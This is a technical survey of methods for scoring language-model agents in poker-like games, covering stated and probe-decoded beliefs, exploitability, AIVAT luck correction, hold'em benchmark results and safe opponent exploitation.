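The rule withholds a belief score if the program can't compute a sound one, for example because there are fewer than 30 usable decisions or the posterior is malformed. It also withholds the score if the run gives no evidence that the model responds to its situation. To test for this, the program groups decisions that have the same legal actions. The model fails if the correct belief changes within a group but the model takes the same action and states the same belief throughout. If no group contains two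 different prompts, the test can't run, and the rule withholds the score for that reason.

In the main runs, Kingston and colleagues kept 123 of 180 belief scores (60 combinations on each of three measures). They withheld 19 combinations on each measure, of which 12 were the repetitive ones mentioned earlier, 2 had too few different games, and 5 failed the test. Those 5 failures are a finding about the model rather than a gap in the data.

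The rule can pass an agent whose action never changes. OLMo's scores in Kuhn poker passed because its stated beliefs varied, although its actions did not. Those beliefs are still worth scoring, but their agreement with an unchanging action is uninformative. An evaluator might reasonably apply a separate rule to each measure, keeping the belief error and withholding the consistency score.

### Two prompts, two opponents

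Agreement may also be low because the belief prompt told the models to assume an opponent that nobody can exploit, while the action prompt didn't describe the opponent. Suppose a model holds the queen and faces an opening bet. When choosing an action, it might assume that the opponent bluffs a lot, put the chance that the opponent holds the jack at 40%, and call. When asked for a belief about an unexploitable opponent, it might answer 20%. Folding is better at 20%, so the check would count the two answers as a contradiction, though each is sensible for its prompt.

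Kingston and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out with their data and plan to repeat the experiment with matching prompts. The belief prompt also gave a three-step procedure for updating probabilities. A model could follow this procedure when asked for a belief even if it did nothing similar when choosing its action.

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) provides some evidence on how much such differences matter. Smolin and Wilder asked each model 16 questions about each of 500 cases in three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, finding the hidden werewolf in a party game, and predicting the results of survey experiments. Three of the questions were about how likely something was, and the other 13 required a decision. They then tested whether a single number per case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, could predict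 the model's answers to questions they had held back.

The most capable models' answers predicted their decisions well, ranking pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A single stated probability had more than 90% of the predictive power of all the other answers combined. So asking a strong model for a probability in a separate call seems to be a good way to measure the belief behind its decisions.

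Weaker models were more sensitive to wording. Smolin and Wilder presented the same choice as a probability threshold, as a pair of penalties for different errors, and as a bet. For example, acting when an event has a probability above one third is equivalent to taking a bet that wins two points if the event happens and loses one if it doesn't. The weaker models often needed a higher degree of belief to take the bet. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models.

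The 12- to 14-billion-parameter models in the card games are closer to the weaker group, so the difference between the two prompts could well explain some of their contradictions. This evidence is only indirect, because Smolin and Wilder changed the description of the decision, not the description of an opponent. Still, it suggests that the same explanation would be less convincing if a frontier model failed the test.

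Separate calls cause a further problem for models that reason at length, because the model may reach a different belief in each call. Smolin and Wilder had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning.

An evaluator can avoid this by letting the agent reason once and copying that text into two new calls, one asking for an action and the other for a belief. The answers then share the same reasoning but can't influence each other. Asking for the belief and then the action in one conversation would be simpler, but it could change the behaviour under test. Sobotka and colleagues found that models' choices shifted considerably when the prompt contained a belief that the researchers had decoded from the model's activations,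 though payoffs did not consistently improve.

### Beliefs decoded from activations

The probes of Sobotka and colleagues are another way to find out what information a model has. Each probe takes a weighted sum of the network's activations at the moment the model chooses its action. The researchers tested Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss-20B in three kinds of game. In their enlarged Kuhn poker, the hidden fact was an opponent's card. In a repeated game where two players simultaneously choose A or B, the model had to work out how often its opponent chose A. In The Chameleon, players give one-word clues about a secret word that one of them doesn't know.

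The probes were more accurate than the models' own answers for four of the five hidden facts. The exception was the secret word in The Chameleon, where the researchers had to use a cruder method instead of a trained probe.

The comparison favours the probes, however, because they learned from games that researchers had labelled with the right answers. In the poker experiment, three copies of the same model played each other, and the probe trained on about 1,300 hands, so it could learn which cards that model tends to bet with. When asked for an opponent's card, the model had to guess how its opponents played.

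Sobotka and colleagues partly address this by training an equally simple predictor on the raw information in the prompt as a control. It came close to the probe at estimating how often the opponent chose A, which mostly requires counting. It did no better than chance at finding the game's equilibrium or identifying which of two types of opponent the model faced, while the probe did much better. So the model's activations contained something that simple counting couldn't produce. But they ran this control only for Llama in the repeated games, so the corresponding question about poker remains open.

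The researchers also checked whether beliefs changed by the right amount after each new observation. Bayes' rule says that the log-odds between two possibilities should change by the log of their likelihood ratio. In Kuhn poker, if an opponent bets the king every time and the jack a third of the time, a bet should change the log-odds of the jack against the king by ln(1/3), or −1.10. An agent that lowers the jack's probability from 50% to 40% changes them by −0.41, which is in the right direction but much too small.

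The decoded beliefs showed more of this under-reaction as games went on. The correlation between actual and correct belief changes fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the repeated games and by the third turn in poker. The models' stated beliefs also became less consistent with Bayes' rule over time.

This test does not require an equilibrium. For poker, Sobotka and colleagues obtained the likelihoods by asking the opposing model what it would do with each possible card. An evaluator whose opponents are also language models could do the same to compute the correct belief about the actual opponent.

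### The 95% estimate

Sobotka and colleagues estimate that the models would have earned more in about 95% of games if they had acted optimally on the decoded beliefs. This estimate is based on 1,000 of the repeated games, not poker. Payoffs in these games were random numbers between 0 and 10, and the opponent chose A with a fixed probability.

Suppose a probe indicates that the opponent chooses A 60% of the time. If action A earns 8 against A and 2 against B, it earns 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 2 = 5.6 on average. If action B always earns 5, the best response is A. A model that chooses A 70% of the time averages 5.42, so it would gain 0.18 by always choosing A.

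The 95% includes any gain, however small. The researchers compared the best response with the model's full set of action probabilities, so a model that chose the better action 99% of the time would still count as having a loss. The size of the loss is more informative. Llama's play closed only 34% of the gap between random and optimal payoffs, and best responses to the decoded beliefs would have closed 96% of the remaining gap.

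Not all of that loss comes from a failure to use beliefs. In half of all games whose payoffs are independent random numbers, one action is better whatever the opponent does. In the paper's sample prompt, for example, B earns 9.6 or 7.9 where A would earn 4.2 or 4.4. A model that chooses A there has failed to compare the payoffs, and its beliefs about the opponent are irrelevant.

The letters also had an effect. Llama often gave A a probability above 0.9 when A was the best response to the decoded belief, but gave B much less when B was the best response. This bias toward A persisted even when the prompt listed B first. Kingston and colleagues' smaller models had a related weakness. Reversing the order of the listed actions changed about a fifth to a quarter of their decisions.

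Newer models do better. For GPT-5.4 mini, acting on its stated beliefs would have improved payoffs in only 8.5% of games with two actions, but in 28.1% of games with three. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could reason before answering, mostly avoided the bias towards particular letters, and Claude often wrote down its beliefs about the opponent as it reasoned. The 95% figure therefore applies to models from 2024 and 2025 that had to answer with a single letter.

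### Does the decoded belief drive the action?

A probe can show that information is present in a model's activations but not that the model uses it. In the steering tests described earlier, Sobotka and colleagues added the probe's weights to the activations and compared the resulting action probabilities with those from a game where the new belief was true. Steering brought the model's probabilities closer to the comparison game's about 70% of the time in the repeated games, but only 50% of the time, which is chance level, for gpt-oss-20B in poker.

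In the poker comparison hand, the opponent really held a stronger card and bet accordingly. The model might therefore act differently because of the bets themselves, which steering doesn't reproduce.

Okcu and colleagues found an even larger gap between reading a model's activations and using them to control its behaviour. They studied gpt-oss-20B in a small maze where it had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. From activations near the end of its reasoning, they could predict fairly well how firmly the model had settled on a move. But when they steered those activations towards a particular move, the model made that move only 3.6% of the time, no more often than with a random change of the same size.

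Editing the text worked much better. The researchers interrupted the reasoning and added a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. When the model's probability for its eventual move was below 70%, its preference switched every time. Even above 95%, it switched 62.5% of the time. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move only 9.6% of the time. The written reasoning can therefore strongly influence the action, but telling the model which move to choose is very different from editing a belief about the maze.

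Changes in belief explained few of the changes in the model's preferred move. Of 682 such changes, only 14 coincided with any of its six reports about the current situation becoming right or wrong. Okcu and colleagues describe three cases in which the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its path and walked into it anyway.

They also report that reasoning made actions more consistent with decoded beliefs, with the average gap falling from 0.467 to 0.268. This result is less secure because the gap depends on how much the model values each position in the maze, which the researchers had to infer from its moves. The inferred values predicted 29% of moves before reasoning and 45% afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. The gap may have shrunk partly because the moves made after reasoning were easier to fit. In a solved card game, the solver supplies the values,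 so this problem doesn't arise.

A steering test may fail because the probe's direction is wrong rather than because the model doesn't use its belief. Sobotka and colleagues argue that their claim holds either way, because accurate information was easily accessible to the network and the network didn't use it in play. That is reasonable as a claim about wasted information, but it leaves open whether the model's stated belief was faithful.

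Suppose an agent with a queen says that the jack is 50% likely and folds, while a probe decodes 15% from its activations. The fold fits the decoded belief, but the agent may have acted on 15% and misreported it, folded out of a habit of folding every queen, or used its stated 50% and made a mistake when comparing the two actions. The probe's greater accuracy doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

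Changing each belief separately could help show whether it influences the action. An experimenter could steer the decoded belief above 25% without changing the text, and separately change the stated belief to 10% without steering. If steering turns folds into calls, the decoded belief has some influence on the action. If editing the text makes no difference, even at decisions where the agent had been calling, the stated belief probably has little influence. Kingston and colleagues plan to run Sobotka and colleagues' probes alongside their own scores, which would at least let them compare the stated, decoded and correct beliefs at the same decision.

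## Scoring whole strategies and matches

An agent can pass all checks of its individual decisions and still be easy to beat, because some weaknesses appear only in how often it takes each action over many hands. In a small game, an evaluator can write down the agent's whole strategy and compute its exploitability. Full hold'em is too large for this, so evaluators have the agent play thousands of hands against a near-equilibrium program and correct the result for luck.

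### Building the agent's policy table

*NashPG* (2025) presents a way to train game-playing programs. It measures a program's exploitability in Kuhn and Leduc poker by querying the program at each information set and computing a best response to the resulting policy.

Those programs return probabilities directly, but a language model usually returns a single action, so the evaluator has to repeat each question and count the answers. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) similarly averages 20 runs at each information set for search programs whose output varies between runs.

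Sampling a model 50 times at each information set takes 600 calls in Kuhn poker, 46,800 in Leduc poker (which has 936 information sets) and more than 1.2 million in one-die Liar's Dice. At one cent per call, that costs $6, $468 and about $12,300. At temperature 0, a model gives nearly the same answer every time, so one call per information set is enough, but the resulting policy can't randomise.

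Even 50 answers per information set leave a lot of sampling error, which on average can only raise the measured exploitability, because the best response exploits chance deviations in the sample as if they were part of the agent's strategy. Suppose player 2 in Kuhn poker follows the equilibrium exactly. The measured frequencies of bluffing with the jack and calling with the queen would each have a standard error of about 7 percentage points, and the measured exploitability would average about 0.03 chips per hand instead of zero, which is more than half the value of the game. One remedy is to find the best response from half of the answers and calculate its winnings against the other half. On average, the result can't exceed the true exploitability.

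The best response also helps locate the weakness. If the best response folds every queen to a bet, the agent bluffs too rarely, and the evaluator can read what the agent wrote when it held a jack. The agent may have known the right bluffing rate but never bluffed, or it may have thought bluffing was pointless. Exploitability is the same in both cases, and it is zero for a program that looks up the equilibrium in a table without reasoning.

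### Agents that remember earlier hands

A policy table assumes that the agent plays each hand the same way, whatever happened in earlier hands. An agent with memory needs a separate table for every possible history. Suppose a player in Kuhn poker always sits in the same seat and remembers its own card, the betting, and any card the opponent revealed. One hand can leave 24 different memories, and ten hands can leave 24¹⁰, or about 6 × 10¹³. Each of these needs a table covering the player's six information sets, so the tables together have more entries than limit hold'em has information sets.

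Memory can also change a model's policy a great deal. Kingston and colleagues measured the share of decisions at which a model took the same action in every hand that offered the same choices. When they gave the models a summary of earlier hands and a transcript of recent ones, this share fell from 100% to 29% for OLMo in Kuhn poker and from 100% to 17% for Mistral in Leduc poker.

More varied play did not clearly lead to better results. The researchers compared each model's losses with those of a random player across 20 match-ups. Without memory, Qwen did worse than the random player in 1 match-up, OLMo in 11 and Mistral in 6. These counts were 7, 12 and 7 with the summary alone, and 4, 9 and 9 with both the summary and the transcript.

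A practical compromise is to freeze the agent's memory after one history, build a table for that history, and repeat this for a few contrasting histories. In Leduc poker, each extra history requires another 46,800 calls. *AlphaExploitem* more simply tests each trained agent once with its history and once with the history hidden. Neither method measures how much an opponent could win by misleading the agent in early hands and exploiting the mistake later.

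An agent that keeps its own reasoning in the conversation also has memory within a hand. If it decides to set a trap on the first round, it may play the second round differently from a fresh copy that sees the same cards and bets. The evaluator should therefore sample later decisions by letting the agent play the hand from the start.

### Taking luck out of a match

When a game is too large for a policy table, the usual fallback is to play a match, but in poker luck easily outweighs skill. *AIVAT* (Burch, Schmid and colleagues, 2016) reports a million simulated hands of no-limit hold'em between two programs, in which the result of a single hand had a standard deviation of about 13 big blinds. With that much variance, the 95% margin of error after 5,000 hands is about ±36 big blinds per 100 hands, while a strong professional wins about 5 per 100.

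AIVAT, short for action-informed value assessment tool, removes much of this luck. The evaluator knows the probability of each card and, if the opponent is a program, of each action the program could have taken. After each such event, AIVAT cancels the estimated gain or loss that the event brought the agent. Li, Chen and Huang (2026), in *AV-AIVAT*, write a simplified version of the formula as

*Y* = *X* + Σₕ [ Σₐ *p*ₕ(*a*) × *v*(*h*, *a*) − *v*(*h*, *A*ₕ) ]

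where *X* is what the agent won and *Y* is the corrected score. The outer sum covers every event *h* with known probabilities, *p*ₕ(*a*) is the probability of outcome *a*, and *A*ₕ is what actually happened. The value *v* is an estimate of what the agent will win from that point on. Each bracket is the average value before the event minus the value after it, so the brackets average zero over many hands. The agent's own decisions get no correction, because the evaluator doesn't know their probabilities.

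The agent couldn't see the program's cards and would have acted the same way whatever they were. The full method therefore also replaces *X* with an average over all the hands the program could have held, weighted by how likely the program was to play each hand as it did. It averages the values *v* in the same way.

Kuhn poker is small enough to show the whole calculation. The agent is player 1 and holds the queen, the program is player 2 and follows the equilibrium, and the values *v* come from the equilibrium. Suppose the agent checks, the program bets and the agent calls. The program then has the jack with probability 1/4 and the king with probability 3/4, so the call is worth −1 chip on average. This value doesn't depend on which card the program turns over.

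The hand was worth −1/18 to the agent before the deal and −1/3 once the agent was dealt the queen, so the correction for this bad card is +5/18. After the agent checked, the hand was still worth −1/3. The program's bet lowered its value to −1, so the correction for the bet is +2/3. The score is −1 + 5/18 + 2/3 = −1/18.

| What happens | Result, averaged over the program's card | Correction for the agent's card | Correction for the program's action | Score |
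|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent checks, program bets, agent calls | −1 | +5/18 | +2/3 | −1/18 |
| Agent checks, program bets, agent folds | −1 | +5/18 | +2/3 | −1/18 |
| Agent checks, program checks | +1 | +5/18 | −4/3 | −1/18 |
| Agent bets, program folds | +1 | +5/18 | −3/2 | −2/9 |
| Agent bets, program calls | −2 | +5/18 | +3/2 | −2/9 |

Checking the queen always scores −1/18, the value of the game. Betting it always scores −2/9. The difference is exactly the 1/6 of a chip that this value mistake loses, so one hand is enough to reveal it. But calling and folding with the queen get the same score, so an agent that always folds it looks perfect however many hands it plays.

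In larger games the values are estimates, so some luck remains in the scores. Burch and colleagues took their no-limit values from a very rough solution, but AIVAT still cut the standard deviation by 68%, so a match needs about a tenth as many hands for the same precision. Li and colleagues found a larger gain in 71,439 hands from 15 language-model set-ups, with a median 54-fold reduction in variance.

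### What can bias the correction

An AIVAT score is right on average for any value estimates, as long as the evaluator sets them before seeing the hands. Bad estimates only leave more luck in the score. The probabilities used in the corrections must be correct. If the log lists a one-in-three chance of a bluff but the program bluffs half the time, the corrections no longer average zero. The evaluator must also choose which events to correct for before seeing their outcomes.

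Kim and Sandholm (2026), in *Heuristic Pathologies and Further Variance Reduction via Uncertainty Propagation*, show that tuning the values after the hands are played can produce false results. They used 10,000 published hands between human professionals and the 2019 poker program Pluribus. When they chose values to make the scores vary as little as possible, all 14 players appeared to win more than 200 bb/100, which is impossible because one player's gain in poker is another's loss. Other choices made Pluribus appear to have won overall or lost overall on the same hands, in both cases with extremely small p-values.

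Li and colleagues show that an evaluator can use finished hands to improve the values during a match, provided that no hand affects its own correction.

### The GTO Wizard Benchmark

In March 2026, Provost and colleagues used AIVAT to score language models against GTO Wizard AI, a near-equilibrium program for no-limit hold'em. In 2022 the program beat Slumbot, the 2018 computer poker champion, by 19.4 bb/100 over 150,000 hands. Each model played 5,000 separate hands without tools, starting each hand with 200 big blinds and writing one or two sentences of reasoning with each action.

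| Player | AIVAT score (bb/100) | Standard deviation of the score | Chips actually won (bb/100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3, extra high reasoning | −16.0 | 3.0 | −26.3 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high reasoning | −17.8 | 3.7 | +29.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 | 4.4 | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −30.8 | 2.3 | −30.4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −41.4 | 6.4 | −53.2 |
| Grok 4, high reasoning | −60.0 | 7.7 | −85.7 |
| Always folds | −64.6 | 1.7 | −63.1 |
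| GPT-4 | −136.2 | 13.1 | −173.1 |
| Always checks or calls | −241.0 | 13.4 | −269.3 |
| Random actions | −284.9 | 15.1 | −301.7 |

GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 both finished ahead in chips, so without the correction they would have seemed to beat the program. Averaging over the hands the program could have held reduced GPT-5.4's winnings from 29.1 to 5.5. AIVAT then subtracted 9.6 for lucky cards and 13.8 for choices by the program that happened to favor GPT-5.4, which left −17.8.

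The best models are far better than GPT-4, which did worse than folding every hand, but they still lose about three times as fast as a strong professional wins. The ranking of the top models is mostly noise. GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4 differ by 1.8, and the standard deviation of that difference is 4.8. Establishing a difference that small would take more than 130,000 hands per model, and GPT-5.4's 5,000 hands already cost $1,915.

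Some of the losses come from misreading the cards. GPT-5.3 got its own hand wrong about 2% of the time, usually by treating two cards of different suits as suited. Once, it held the ace of hearts and the six of spades and praised the hand's "strong suited playability". The model mostly makes this mistake when it first sees its cards, and the mistake persists for the rest of the hand. An evaluator can find such errors without a solver by comparing the model's text with its cards.

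The models also mix their actions much less than the program does, and Provost and colleagues think the models are probably highly exploitable. The benchmark can't confirm this because, as its creators stress, it measures only value mistakes. A score of −16 means an opponent who adapts to GPT-5.3 could win at least about 16 bb/100, and possibly far more.

The models may have reasoned well even though they didn't mix. They were prompted to maximise their winnings against a solver that approximates an equilibrium, and frequency mistakes don't reduce expected winnings against such an opponent. An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can mix should tell it that its opponent studies its play.

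### PokerSkill and newer models

*PokerSkill*, from May 2026, tests how much expert advice helps against the same program. Experienced players among its authors wrote rules for about 60 betting patterns and 23 types of hand. At each decision, ordinary code reads the cards and the betting, selects the relevant rules and narrows the options. The language model then chooses from the remaining options. The paper reports results in thousandths of a big blind per hand, which are divided by ten to give the bb/100 figures in the table.

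| Player | Ordinary prompt | With PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, extra high reasoning | −13.2 ± 2.5 | −5.7 ± 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −20.4 ± 4.4 | −8.0 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −17.0 ± 2.8 | −8.7 ± 6.4 |
| The rules without a language model | – | −13.2 ± 1.9 |

The ± figures are one standard error. Each PokerSkill result comes from at least 5,000 hands.

The rules alone did as well as GPT-5.5 alone, and the two together did better than either. GPT-5.5 with the rules beat the rules alone by 7.5, more than two and a half standard errors, so the model's choices probably helped. The advantage is within the noise for the two Claude models. The rules alone are also a fairly weak baseline, because that version always took the first option on the list.

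We can't tell from the improvement how much of the models' trouble is strategic, because the code that selects the rules also identifies the hand correctly. This prevents blunders like one the paper quotes. Claude Opus 4.6 held a four and a seven, and the shared cards were a five, two fours and two threes, but the model wrote that it had a king and a queen and "complete air". The paper says it held three fours, but it had a full house.

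*PokerSkill* also points out that its agents lose to GTO Wizard AI more slowly than Slumbot did. The comparison is rough, since Slumbot's result comes from the 2022 match and GTO Wizard AI may have changed since then.

GPT-5.5's −5.7 is the best published result here for a language model without a solver. GTO Wizard's *AI Poker Leaderboard* states that no major language model has beaten the company's program. These scores only cover models up to spring 2026, so they may well understate what current models can do.

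### When a match may stop

A hand can cost up to 38 cents, so an evaluator has a good reason to stop a match once the result looks clear. But an ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if the evaluator fixed the number of hands in advance. An evaluator who checks after every hand has thousands of chances to mistake luck for a real difference between the players.

Li and colleagues measured this problem by shifting the AIVAT scores from their 15 set-ups so that the true average was zero, and drawing 2,000 simulated matches of 5,000 hands each. Starting at the 30th hand, they checked the interval after every hand and stopped as soon as it excluded zero. Under this rule, they declared a winner or loser in 1,227 of the 2,000 matches, a false-positive rate of 61%. Half of these false claims came within 59 hands.

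AV-AIVAT ("anytime-valid" AIVAT) replaces the ordinary interval with a confidence sequence, a series of wider intervals, one after each hand. There is at least a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value, so the evaluator can stop at any time, for any reason.

One version provides this guarantee only in the limit of long matches. In the same simulation, it wrongly excluded zero in 10.4% of matches, about twice the intended rate but far below 61%. It also detected real differences quickly. With a true effect of 20 bb/100, roughly what Claude Opus 4.6 lost, it detected the effect in every match, after a median of 173 hands. With an effect of 10 bb/100, it detected it in 81% of matches, after a median of about 960 hands.

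The other version has an exact guarantee, but it needs a firm limit *B* on how large a single corrected score can be. After *t* hands, the margin of error can't be smaller than

4 × *B* × ln(2/α) / *t*

where α is the permitted error rate. With *B* at 200 big blinds and α at 5%, a margin of 10 bb/100 takes at least 29,500 hands, however little luck remains in the scores. Even that is optimistic, because 200 big blinds limits the chips that can change hands, and nobody has proved that it limits the corrected score. In Leduc poker, where Li and colleagues could prove a limit, it was 117 chips for corrected scores, compared with 13 for the raw result.

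The paper's claim that AIVAT makes evaluation 74 times cheaper applies to a margin of one big blind per hand, or 100 bb/100. That margin is too wide to separate the best model in the GTO Wizard Benchmark from the player who always folds, since they are only 49 bb/100 apart. Early stopping is useful for showing that a model loses to the program, but much less useful for ranking models that play about equally well.

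### Strong reasoning in small poker games

weyxie's blog post *Game-theoretic reasoning scales in general and with test-time compute* reports a more favourable result for language models. The models played simplified poker games set on the river, the last betting round, after all the cards are dealt. The test measured how much a model lost against an equilibrium opponent and against an opponent that adapted to the model, and how well the model exploited a fixed strategy. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 all did poorly without written reasoning. With written reasoning, Sonnet and Opus did well on all three measures and came close to equilibrium, while Haiku still did poorly.

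weyxie concludes that the models can reason about such games from first principles, and that they struggle in full poker because they lack expertise and learned from confusing material. The post is a self-described quick write-up with no scores or sample sizes, so it is weak evidence by itself. It does fit with the results of Shadarevian and colleagues, whose frontier models played at the equilibrium value in newly invented betting games, and with the gains from PokerSkill's rules.

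A river game can also be easy because it requires little calculation. Suppose a player has either an unbeatable hand or nothing and bets the size of the pot. The opponent risks one pot to win two, so calling breaks even when one bet in three is a bluff. A bluff risks one pot to win one, so it breaks even when the opponent calls half the time. A model can solve this with two lines of algebra. At the start of a hold'em hand, it would have to consider three more betting rounds and the 1,225 hands its opponent might hold. Knowledge of poker replaces some of that calculation, so a model that loses at full poker may have lost because it lacked knowledge, because the game required too much calculation, or both.

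Missing knowledge explains neither the misread suits nor why the models in Foster's tests worked out the right mixture and then failed to play it. weyxie doesn't say whether the river scores came from probabilities the models stated or from actions they took, which could make a large difference.

An evaluator could test the explanation by taking river positions from full hold'em and giving the model the probabilities of both players' possible hands. If the model plays close to the solver's strategy when given these probabilities but badly when it has to infer them from the earlier betting, its problem is with that inference. If it plays badly in both cases, it has trouble with the river decision itself.

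## When departing from the equilibrium is not a mistake

Most of the scores described so far use an equilibrium policy as the right answer. That is a safe standard against an unknown opponent in a two-player zero-sum game, but an agent that has noticed a weakness in its opponent can earn more by departing from the equilibrium. In games with three or more players, or where players' interests partly align, equilibrium play may not even be safe.

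### An opponent who never bluffs

Suppose player 2 in Kuhn poker never bets the jack after a check but otherwise follows the equilibrium. If player 1 checks the queen and player 2 bets, player 2 must have the king. Calling loses two chips and folding loses one, so every call is an error. The equilibrium policy still calls between a third and two thirds of the time, depending on *a*.

An agent might correctly write "this opponent never bluffs, so a bet means the king", and it would then be right to fold every queen. But if the reference has *a* = 1/3, it calls two thirds of the time, so the agent's action frequencies are at a total variation distance of 2/3 from the reference. Its stated belief is also 0.25 away from the equilibrium posterior. Another agent could get a perfect score on both measures by calling two thirds of the time and giving the jack a probability of 25%, though each call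 against this opponent loses one more chip than folding would. Value loss doesn't distinguish the two agents, because it assumes an equilibrium opponent.

The next table shows what player 1 can earn from this opponent, and what each policy risks against an opponent who adapts.

| Player 1's policy | Average against the player who never bluffs | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Any equilibrium policy | −1/18 | 0 |
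| Equilibrium with *a* = 0, but folds every queen to a bet | 0 | 1/9 |
| Equilibrium with *a* = 1/3, but folds every queen to a bet | +1/18 | 2/9 |
| Bets every king, never bluffs, folds every queen to a bet | +1/18 | 5/18 |

The opponent's failure to bluff is a frequency mistake, so the equilibrium policy earns no more here than against a perfect opponent. The last two policies are both best responses, but the one that never bluffs takes an unnecessary risk. It makes an opening bet only with the king, so an opponent who notices can fold every other card.

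The agent also needs evidence for its claim. At equilibrium, player 2 checks the jack two times in three, so a run of eight checked jacks would happen by chance about 4% of the time. Player 2 holds the jack in a third of hands, so seeing eight of these checks takes about 24 hands even if player 1 always checks, and an agent that announces after three hands that its opponent never bluffs is guessing, even if it is right.

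### Other standards for a good decision

If the opponent is a program with a known policy, the evaluator can compute the best response to it and score each action by its value against that program. The values must assume that the program also makes the opponent's later decisions. Kingston and colleagues took these values from the reference policy instead, so their consistency check gives no credit for exploiting the actual opponent. Scoring against the known opponent is fair if the agent has been told how the opponent plays or has watched it for long enough. An agent that hasn't been told can't know on the first hand that it should fold the queen.

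An evaluator can also score the agent against the agent's own stated model of its opponent, for example "it bluffs with one jack in five". A bet then comes from the jack with probability 0.2/1.2, or 1/6, so calling with the queen is worth −4/3 and folding is worth −1. An agent that states this model and calls has contradicted itself. The evaluator can separately check the stated bluffing rate against the opponent's policy. In a larger game, the agent is unlikely to describe every decision its opponent could face, so the evaluator has to fill the gaps, usually with the reference policy.

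Neither standard accounts for the risk of misjudging the opponent. If player 2's bluffing rate is even slightly below one in three, the best response is to fold every queen, but that policy loses a lot if the estimated rate is wrong or the opponent changes its play.

### Limiting the risk

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, introduced a compromise called the restricted Nash response. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) defines it using a modified game in which the opponent must follow a fixed model with probability *p* and otherwise plays freely. Only the opponent knows which case applies. With *p* = 0 the solution is an ordinary equilibrium, and with *p* = 1 it is a best response to the model.

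Suppose the model in Kuhn poker is the player 2 who never bluffs. If *p* is below 2/3, the free version can bluff often enough to bring the overall bluffing rate back to one in three, so player 1 has no reason to depart from the equilibrium. If *p* is above 2/3, the overall rate stays below one in three even if the free version bluffs with every jack, so player 1 should fold every queen. Player 1 should also keep bluffing with a third of its jacks, because the free version would otherwise fold its queens to opening bets. This policy is in the third row of the table and is the less exploitable of the two best responses.

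At exactly *p* = 2/3, player 1 does equally well with either policy or a mixture of the two. Therefore, no policy can gain more from this opponent than half of its own exploitability. If exploitability is capped at 1/9 of a chip, player 1 can gain at most 1/18 of a chip over the equilibrium, and the policy in the second row achieves this.

Jeary and Turrini (2023), in *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies*, describe the stricter goal of exploiting an opponent while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game. On a single hand of Kuhn poker, this goal rules out any gain from exploiting the player who never bluffs. They also point out that existing methods typically start from a known equilibrium, while programs for full no-limit hold'em have only an approximate one.

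### Certified exploitation in Leduc poker

*Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits* (Li and Huang, July 2026) presents a program that learns about its opponent during play and checks the risk of each new policy before using it. It starts with an equilibrium policy and counts the opponent's actions in 12 broad kinds of situation. It treats an action frequency as a weakness only when a confidence sequence puts it more than 10 percentage points from the equilibrium frequency. The program then models the opponent using the smallest deviation consistent with the data.

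The program next computes a restricted response to this model. Before playing this policy, it calculates the policy's exploitability with an exact best response over the whole game, and rejects the policy if its exploitability is above a cap. A bad model of the opponent can therefore reduce the program's winnings, but can't make it more exploitable than the cap.

Li and Huang tested it in Leduc poker with a cap of 0.15 chips per hand, where the ante is one chip. Of the 24 scripted opponents, 12 followed the equilibrium except for one or two blunders, and 12 made small deviations throughout the game. Each match lasted 800 hands, and the gains in the table are averages over the last fifth of each match.

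| Method | Gain (chips per hand) | Opponents exploited | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium policy | 0 (baseline) | 0 of 24 | – |
| Exact best response to the true opponent | +1.169 | 24 of 24 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the learned model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | +0.227 | 13 of 24 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response with *p* fixed at 0.5 | +0.193 | 13 of 24 | 0.143 |
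| Restricted response with the cap enforced | +0.209 | 13 of 24 | 0.150 |

The capped program earned almost as much as the half-and-half mixture, with far less exploitability. It did only slightly better than a restricted response with a fixed *p*, which also happened to stay below the cap. With the check, staying below the cap doesn't depend on a lucky choice of *p*. In a smaller comparison, fixing *p* at 0.7 gave an exploitability of 0.248.

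The baseline of zero needs some care because the paper defines gain as winnings above the value of the game, and an equilibrium policy would also win more than that value against an opponent who folds the best possible hand. Equilibrium play would therefore have earned part of the +0.209.

The cap protected the program against hostile opponents. One opponent computed a new best response whenever the program changed its policy. The program's worst expected loss against it was 0.063 chips per hand with the cap and 1.79 without it. Another opponent played badly at first and then switched to punishing the program's response. The program lost 0.009 chips per hand to that opponent with the cap and 1.25 without it.

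The program still captured only 18% of what a best response would have earned, mainly because small deviations take so long to confirm. Li and Huang estimate that detecting a shift in a frequency from 10% to 28% takes around a thousand observations, but 800 hands gave 40 to 155 observations of each kind of situation. In runs with a different statistical test, the program acted against 1 of the 12 opponents with small deviations after 800 hands, 5 after 2,400 and 7 after 5,000.

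These results suggest that a fairer target for an agent that has to learn about its opponent is what a careful statistical method gains from the same evidence. A language model that gained 0.2 chips per hand from these opponents would be far below the best response but would have done about as well as that method. The exact check is practical only in small games, and none of the opponents was a language model.

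### When equilibrium policies don't fit together

In a two-player zero-sum game, equilibrium policies are exchangeable: if two pairs of policies are both equilibria, player 1's policy from one pair also forms an equilibrium with player 2's policy from the other. Player 1's policy guarantees at least the value of the game, and player 2's policy allows player 1 no more than that, so neither player can gain by changing. A player therefore doesn't need to know which equilibrium the opponent has chosen.

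MacQueen and Wright (2023), in *Guarantees for Self-Play in Multiplayer Games via Polymatrix Decomposability*, use a small coordination game to show how this fails. Each cell gives the row player's payoff and then the column player's.

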